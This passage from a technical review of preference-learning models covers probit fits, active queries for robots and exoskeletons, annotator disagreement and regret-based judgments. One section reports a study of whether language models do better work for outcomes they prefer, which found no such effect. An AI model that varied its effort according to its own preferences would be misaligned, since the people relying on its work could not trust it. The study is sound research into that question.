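|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear reward, chosen queries | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The ranges are standard errors. The Gaussian process with chosen queries was significantly better than each alternative on both measures. But each person answered only five test queries, for a total of 50 answers, so an accuracy of 0.74 means 37 correct predictions and 0.62 means 31. The ratings are stronger evidence because they show larger differences and measure what a user would care about.

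The linear reward and the random queries were equally accurate, but the linear reward produced much worse shots because a linear reward is always highest at the edge of the robot's range. Its shots got good ratings only occasionally, when the person's favourite target was near an edge.

The study separates the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of a flexible reward function. It does not compare link functions, since no two methods differed only in their link. A Gaussian process with logistic noise might have done equally well. The probit and logistic curves are so similar that 15 queries per person would almost certainly have been too few to detect a difference.

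### Searching only for the best trajectory

Sometimes a designer needs only the best trajectory, not the whole reward function. For example, the wearer of a robotic exoskeleton wants the most comfortable gait and doesn't need an accurate ranking of uncomfortable ones. Bıyık and colleagues call this problem reward optimization.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, searched for comfortable gaits for Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that can walk without crutches. Engineers can compute stable gaits for it, but they have no formula that predicts which ones feel comfortable. The program therefore used the probit model and a Gaussian process to learn which gaits in a precomputed library the wearer preferred. It chose gaits to compare by Thompson sampling, the idea behind Dueling Posterior Sampling. It drew random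 reward functions from the posterior, had the wearer walk with the best gait under each, and asked which gaits the wearer preferred.

Tucker and colleagues added two ways to get more information from each walk. The wearer can compare a new gait with earlier ones they still remember, and can suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. The program treats a suggestion as a comparison in which the wearer preferred the suggested gait, and the designer can give it less weight than an ordinary answer.

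They tested these additions on 100 artificial reward functions, each with two gait parameters, allowing 150 trials per function. Suggestions always helped. The slowest version compared gaits in separate pairs, which yields only 75 comparisons from 150 trials, while comparing each new gait with the previous one yields 149. When three people used the exoskeleton to find their preferred step length, the program settled on a similar but distinct value for each.

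*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the method to more gait parameters. In each round, the program searches only along a single line through the parameter space, so it needs rewards for only a small subset of gaits.

In their 2023 journal version, Bıyık and colleagues instead require each query to include the current favourite, the trajectory with the highest posterior mean. The program chooses the other trajectory using the information-gain formula. It avoids trajectories that are almost certainly worse than the favourite, because the answer is already predictable. This is a simpler variant of choosing the query that gives the most information about which trajectory is best. That calculation is far too slow, because the program would have to draw many reward functions, keep only those with a particular maximum,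 and repeat the process for every plausible maximum.

They compared this variant with unrestricted information gain, Thompson sampling and random queries in three simulations. The new simulation was Swimmer, a three-link robot described by ten features. They ran each method 50 times with up to 200 queries, drawing the true reward functions from the Gaussian process prior. They measured regret, which here is the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the one the program would pick.

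| Simulation | Features | Lowest regret after few queries | Lowest regret by 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosser | 2 | All but random queries similar | All but random queries similar |
| Driver | 4 | Favourite against challenger | Unrestricted information gain |
| Swimmer | 10 | Favourite against challenger | Favourite against challenger |

Comparing the favourite with a challenger reduces regret quickly because the program uses no queries to rank bad trajectories. In Driver, this method eventually fell behind, probably because it sometimes ruled out a region that contained the best trajectory. It also learned the overall reward function poorly, so unrestricted queries are better for a designer who may later need that function for another purpose.

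The methods also differ greatly in speed. With 1,000 trajectories to choose from, unrestricted information gain took about 83 seconds to produce each query, which is a long time for a person to wait. Fixing one trajectory cut this to 0.12 seconds, mainly because it left about 1,000 pairs to evaluate instead of nearly 500,000. Thompson sampling took less than 0.01 seconds.

With human answers, however, Thompson sampling had higher regret than both information-gain methods in Driver, and eventually in Swimmer too. Each query in this version compared the winner of the previous query with the best trajectory under a new draw from the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the two trajectories often had similar rewards, which made the answers noisy, and they propose changing Thompson sampling to avoid such pairs. These pairs should become more common as the posterior narrows, because most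 draws then give nearly the same best trajectory.

Their measure of regret counts only the program's final choice, not the quality of the trajectories the person experienced along the way. This omission matters little to someone watching a simulated car, but someone wearing an exoskeleton has to walk with every gait in the experiment. Thompson sampling concentrates on gaits that are likely to be good, so a designer might accept the less informative answers it gets to spare the wearer some uncomfortable walks.

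## Where the assumptions about people fail

Even well-chosen queries are of little use if the response model misdescribes the people who answer them. Besides lapses, a wrong link function and correlated noise, three assumptions that designers usually make without comment can cause problems: that every trajectory is equally hard to judge, that all the answers reflect one set of preferences, and that people compare the total reward of what they see. Designers can relax each of these assumptions and still use Φ.

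### When some trajectories are harder to judge

Let μA and σA be the mean and standard deviation of the perceived reward of trajectory A, so that μA is the reward R(A). If the errors on A and B are independent, their variances add, and

P(A chosen) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)).

This is Thurstone's Case III. It reduces to the usual probit model when the standard deviations are equal. The better trajectory still wins more than half the time, but its win rate now depends on how hard both trajectories are to judge as well as on their rewards.

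Suppose a mini-golf robot can play a plain shot, a trick shot off two walls or a weak shot. The player finds the trick shot hard to judge, so its σ is 2, while σ is 0.5 for the other two. The mean rewards are 1 for the plain shot, 1.5 for the trick shot and 0 for the weak shot.

| Comparison | True difference | How often the better shot wins | Difference inferred if every σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
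| Plain against weak | 1 | 92% | 1.00 |
| Trick against weak | 1.5 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Trick against plain | 0.5 | 60% | 0.17 |

If the robot compares each good shot only with the weak one, an equal-noise model ranks the plain shot well above the trick shot, even though the player prefers the trick shot. More answers to the same two queries would make the robot more confident in the wrong ranking.

Unequal noise can also be very hard to detect in the data. Thurstone imagined three samples of handwriting, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the sample below it. Judges prefer the second to the first, and the third to the second, 71% of the time, yet the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first. An equal-noise model would assign both gaps the same size. It would also predict that the third sample beats the first 86.6% of the time, when the true figure is 84.5%. An experimenter would need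 more than 1,100 answers on that pair to detect the difference.

### Estimating separate noise scales

We can't determine both the mean and the noise of a new trajectory's reward from a single proportion, but we can from comparisons with two reference trajectories. Suppose the references have mean rewards of 0 and 2, each with a σ of 1, and the player chooses a new shot over the first 75% of the time and over the second 41% of the time. The corresponding z values are 0.67 and −0.22, a difference of 0.89. Since the references' mean rewards differ by 2, the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 2/0.89, or about 2.24. Subtracting the reference's variance gives 2.24² − 1 ≈ 4, so the new shot has a σ of about 2. Its mean reward is 0.67 × 2.24, or about 1.5.

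This takes many answers. With 100 answers per reference, the range within one standard error of the estimate of σ is about 1.6 to 2.6. When nothing is known in advance, n trajectories have 2n − 2 unknowns, twice as many as under equal noise.

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone tested whether the extra unknowns were worth including. He asked 250 pupils at a Chicago high school which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, using all 78 pairs from a list of 13. He estimated the dispersion for each nationality or race from the spread of its z values against the others. When the noise is large, the z values bunch together, so a narrow spread indicates a large dispersion.

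The fitted proportions differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.0355 with equal dispersions and 0.0249 with separate dispersions. A model with twelve more unknowns would fit somewhat better anyway, and Thurstone did not test it on new answers. But sampling error among 250 pupils would produce an average error of only about 0.02, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the error in the equal-dispersion model. Thurstone warned that the estimates of the individual dispersions were rough.

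Each pupil answered each pair only once, so the dispersions combine each pupil's own uncertainty with disagreement between pupils. Thurstone interpreted the largest dispersion, for Jews, as wide variation in the pupils' attitudes. A large fitted σ therefore does not show that anyone found the comparison difficult.

### Language models as respondents

It is much easier to collect thousands of answers from a language model than from people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the unequal-noise formula to measure what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using active learning to choose the pairs and presenting each pair in both orders. From the answers, they fitted a mean and a variance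 for every outcome.

Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. In the largest, the probability of a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models set to answer deterministically, so a repeated question should normally get the same answer. The fitted variances therefore mostly describe inconsistency between orders and between pairs, whereas Thurstone's σ describes changes from one occasion to the next. For example, a model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose each outcome half the time once the two orders are combined, which looks like indifference.

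Zhou and Ackerman fitted each model separately on religions, animals, countries and policies, with 136 to 168 outcomes per fit. A typical fit used about 9,100 answers. On held-out pairs, the fitted means predicted the models' choices 94.4% of the time. Some of these comparisons were easy because many outcomes differed in the number of lives saved.

The researchers then tested whether the preferences affected the models' work. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, where winning would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the test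 could detect better work. A good probit fit therefore shows that a respondent's choices are orderly, but not that the fitted rewards motivate anything else the respondent does.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of fit in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* to detect damage from further training. They ask a model to compare 500 items, fit the rewards, and average |2P − 1| over pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. The score is 0% if every choice is a coin flip and 100% if every choice is certain. Qwen3-14B scored 65.3% before further training. Training the finished model on documents about a fictional world reduced the score to 33.4%. When they instead trained an earlier version on the documents and transferred the change to the finished model, the score was 44.5%.

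As with people, choices alone cannot show whether the model's preferences have weakened or its answers have become noisier. Fixing every σ at 1 halves the number of unknowns but does not remove this ambiguity.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A program that sees each trajectory only once could predict how noisy it is from its content. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does something similar for text. Its reward model reads a response and gives a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, instead of a single score. The probability of choosing A over B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

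P(A chosen) = sum over ratings s of P(A's rating is s) × P(B's rating is below s).

One way to model preferences is to draw each item's rating from a probability distribution and prefer the item with the higher rating. If A is rated 7 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, and B is always rated 5, A wins 60% of the time. The logistic and probit models are special cases of this approach with continuous ratings. Neither allows a distribution with two peaks, which could represent the ratings of a joke that half of the annotators love and half hate.

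Annotators' choices alone cannot always show which response is divisive. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B. The model can fit this split by giving A a rating of 2 or 8 with equal probability and B a rating of 5, but it fits equally well with the two distributions swapped. Comparing A and B with other responses may show which one is divisive, as may separate labels. In a second version of the model, some responses in the training data are also labeled good, normal or bad, which ties the ratings to an absolute standard that comparisons cannot supply.

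On four benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter version without these labels averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. Adding the labels changed the averages by at most about a point. The two models differ in size and in the language model they are built on, so the gap is not all due to the distributions. The benchmarks also measure whether a model picks the right response, which it could do well while badly misjudging how much people disagree.

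### When the answers come from many people

Most reward models for language, and some for robots, combine answers from many people. The model is fitted to the combined proportion, which depends both on how noisy each person's choices are and on how much people disagree. Suppose half the people have a reward difference Δ of 2σ in favour of A and the other half have 2σ in favour of B. The first group chooses A 92% of the time and the second chooses it 8% of the time. Together they choose A 50% of the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent.

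| Population | A chosen | Two answers from the same person agree | Answers from two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has Δ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half have 2σ, half −2σ | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Everyone has Δ = 0.62σ | 67% | 56% | 56% |
| 70% have 2σ, 30% have −2σ | 67% | 85% | 56% |

Asking the same people twice would usually distinguish the first row from the second, and the last row from the one before it, but asking more people once each never would. In the last row, a pooled probit model would fit a Δ of 0.62σ, although nobody in the population has a preference nearly that weak.

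Disagreement is less harmful when it follows a normal distribution. If Δ varies between people with mean m and standard deviation τ, the pooled choice probability is

P(A chosen) = Φ(m/√(2σ² + τ²)).

This is still a probit, with disagreement added to the noise. With m = 2σ and τ = 2σ, people choose A 79% of the time instead of 92%. The program would predict the pooled answers correctly but underestimate each person's consistency. If some pairs are more controversial than others, τ varies between pairs, and the equal-noise model fails again.

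In 1927, Thurstone thought it safe to assume that opinions of a handwriting sample are normally distributed across a group, unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the sample. Political questions split people in this way, and a robot's driving style might too.

A split can even leave a population with no consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the people rank three trajectories A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, with a reward gap of 2σ between neighbours. Each person has an ordinary reward function, but the population chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 61.5% of the time. If the program has equal numbers of answers for each pair, the single reward function that fits them best gives all three trajectories the same reward.

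Pooling also limits how much a strong preference counts. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by σ and the other 30% prefer B by 4σ. The average reward difference favours B by 0.5σ, but A wins 53% of the comparisons, because people who strongly prefer B can at most choose it every time. Whether the average is the right target is an ethical question, and comparisons alone do not put the two groups' rewards on a common scale.

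In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) treat such problems as a mismatch between the process that produced the answers and the one the program assumes. In a simulation where the two matched, a neural network recovered an artificial annotator's two-peaked preferences from about 33,000 comparisons. They warn that a mismatch can produce badly tuned models, and that diverse viewpoints in a population are a likely cause.

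### Modelling people, groups and competence

The simplest repair is to fit a separate reward function to each person, as Bıyık and colleagues did in the mini-golf study. This requires enough answers from everyone. When each person gives only a few, a program can assume that people belong to a small number of types and learn one reward function per type. The likelihood of a person's answers is then an average over types:

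sum over types of (share of the population × product of Φ(z) over that person's answers).

The product has to stay inside the sum because a person keeps the same type from one answer to the next. In the evenly split population, one "A" answer raises the probability that the person belongs to the group that likes A from 50% to 92%, and a second raises it to 99%. The program therefore needs a record of which answers came from the same person. A data set without annotators' identities, or with only one answer from each annotator, lacks most of this information.

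Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, describe the users of a language model as a mixture of types with logistic noise. Instead of refining the reward, they have the model give k responses and let the user pick a favourite. They prove that a suitable method can guarantee a probability of at least k/(k + 1) that a random user likes one of the k responses at least as much as the response of any rival model that gives only one. Four responses guarantee 80%, and no method can guarantee more in general.

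Offering several responses helps only if they differ. Cai and Zheng show that methods which settle on the majority's favourite can produce the same response k times, in which case the extra responses guarantee almost nothing beyond one half. Offering several options is also easier in a chat window than in a self-driving car, which has to choose one way to take a corner.

People can also differ in how well they know what is good. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence with two numbers. The first, β, measures how deliberately the rater chooses. At zero the answers are random, and at very high values the rater always picks the trajectory they think is better. The second, λ, measures how well the rater knows the true reward weights. The rater's own version of each weight differs from the true one by a normal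 error with standard deviation 1/λ.

More answers from the same rater reduce the uncertainty due to β, but not the error due to λ. If λ is 2, each of the rater's weights is typically off by about 0.5, and a program that asked that rater ten thousand questions would estimate the weights very precisely but with the same error. Averaging over ten independent raters would reduce the error to about 0.16. Agnihotri and colleagues use a logistic link, but the distinction would be the same with a probit.

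Agnihotri and colleagues found that an algorithm that knew the competence of the rater behind an existing data set learned a better policy than one that did not. A designer would have to estimate this competence, λ, and could not infer it from the rater's consistency, because a confident rater with mistaken views also gives very consistent answers. The model also assumes there is a true reward for raters to be wrong about. When people want different things, they note, λ instead describes how close one user's preferences are to those of the general population.

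### Total reward or regret

Every model so far has used R(A) − R(B) as its input, and when people judge short clips, R is nearly always the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this sum is the wrong quantity. Their example is two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape lowers the reward during a clip, so the clip that ends just before the crash has the higher total. Most people would presumably prefer the clip in which the car avoids the crash.

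Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, and a clip shows two steps.

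| Clip | Reward during the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The totals are equal, so a model based on total reward predicts that people choose each clip half the time. A regret model predicts that they prefer the steps towards the goal. The response curve itself need not change. In probit form,

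P(A chosen) = Φ((regret of B − regret of A)/(√2σ)),

which gives 92% in this example if σ = 2. Knox and colleagues use the logistic curve.

When luck affects the result, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected outcome of each action, not the actual outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average therefore has positive regret even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how the experimenter words the question.

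The two quantities give the same predictions if both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no randomness. The mini-golf shots meet these conditions. The difference matters most for clips taken from the middle of a task, such as the one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used.

### What each model can recover

Knox and colleagues prove that regret has a theoretical advantage. Suppose people answer infinitely many queries about every pair of clips of a given length. If they choose the lower-regret clip more than half the time, and choose each clip equally often when the regrets are equal, their answers are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The theorem does not assume a particular noise curve, so it covers the probit, the logistic and the noiseless rule.

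The proof uses the fact that regret is never negative and is zero only when every action in the clip is optimal. Clips with zero regret therefore rank highest. They show which actions are best in each state, which is all a program needs to identify the optimal policies.

When people judge by total reward, their choices do not always provide enough information to find the best policy. If they compare totals without error, their answers reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to choose between a safe action and a gamble. Noisy answers solve that problem, but adding a constant to the reward at every step can still change the best policy without changing people's choices between clips of equal length. For example, adding 2 points to every step turns a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, so the best policy becomes to avoid the goal forever.

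The theorem assumes that people compare regret and that the program can compute it. Regret takes a lot of computation because V depends on the reward function being learned, so the program has to recompute V whenever the weights change. Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation for linear rewards. They prepare a set of policies in advance and record the features each one collects on average from every state. For any new weights, they quickly score all these policies and use the best score as an estimate of V. The fitting problem is also no longer convex in general, unlike ordinary probit regression.

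### The delivery experiment

To find out what people compare, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van driving on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step took away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The workers learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had not understood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

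The average negative log-likelihood on answers left out of the fitting measures how well each model predicts, and lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69, while the total reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The two models' scores correspond to giving the observed answers typical probabilities of 54% and 57%, so neither model predicted individual answers well. This is partly because workers could answer "same", and no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers.

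A second analysis supports regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in the two groups of pairs large enough to test.

Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy under each. With small sets of answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced one, although the regret model's policies were usually slightly better. They had collected some of the data only to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that data.

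The experiment gives good evidence that people consider where a clip leads, but they may follow regret less closely in other settings. The workers had just learned the rules and been told to maximise the van's earnings. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may have little idea of the best possible action, and so be unable to judge how far the robot fell short of it.

### What people think the robot can do

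Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question the assumption that people judge a robot against perfect behaviour. For example, a short road along a cliff may be the best route for a flawless driver but too dangerous for a clumsy one. A person who thinks a robot car is clumsy may therefore prefer the longer route, even if the clip shows the car driving along the cliff safely. To account for this, Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy the person believes the robot will follow.

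A simulation then tested which belief would be most useful for training. In a grid with two cliffs, the robot took random actions at a fixed rate, and a program generated answers while assuming either the true rate or a different one. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Robot's rate of random actions | Answers assume no random actions | Answers assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
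| 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| 0.5 | −8.5 | −7.4 |

When the robot was very unreliable, assuming it was perfect made the results worse, because it learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. The effect was modest, however, and at a rate of 0.1 the false assumption gave better results than the true one.

To test whether beliefs affect real answers, researchers first showed one group of people a simulated car driving well and another group the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips from the driving simulator, in which one clip was faster but left less room for error and the other was slower and safer. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each. The group that saw the crash chose the safer clips more often than the group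 that saw good driving (p = 0.015).

The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Their study shows that beliefs about a robot can change preferences, but they did not test whether the new model predicts answers better than ordinary regret or total reward. If the effect holds more widely, a person could give different answers about the same clips as a robot improves. The researchers suggest telling people about a robot's limitations before they answer, and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training.
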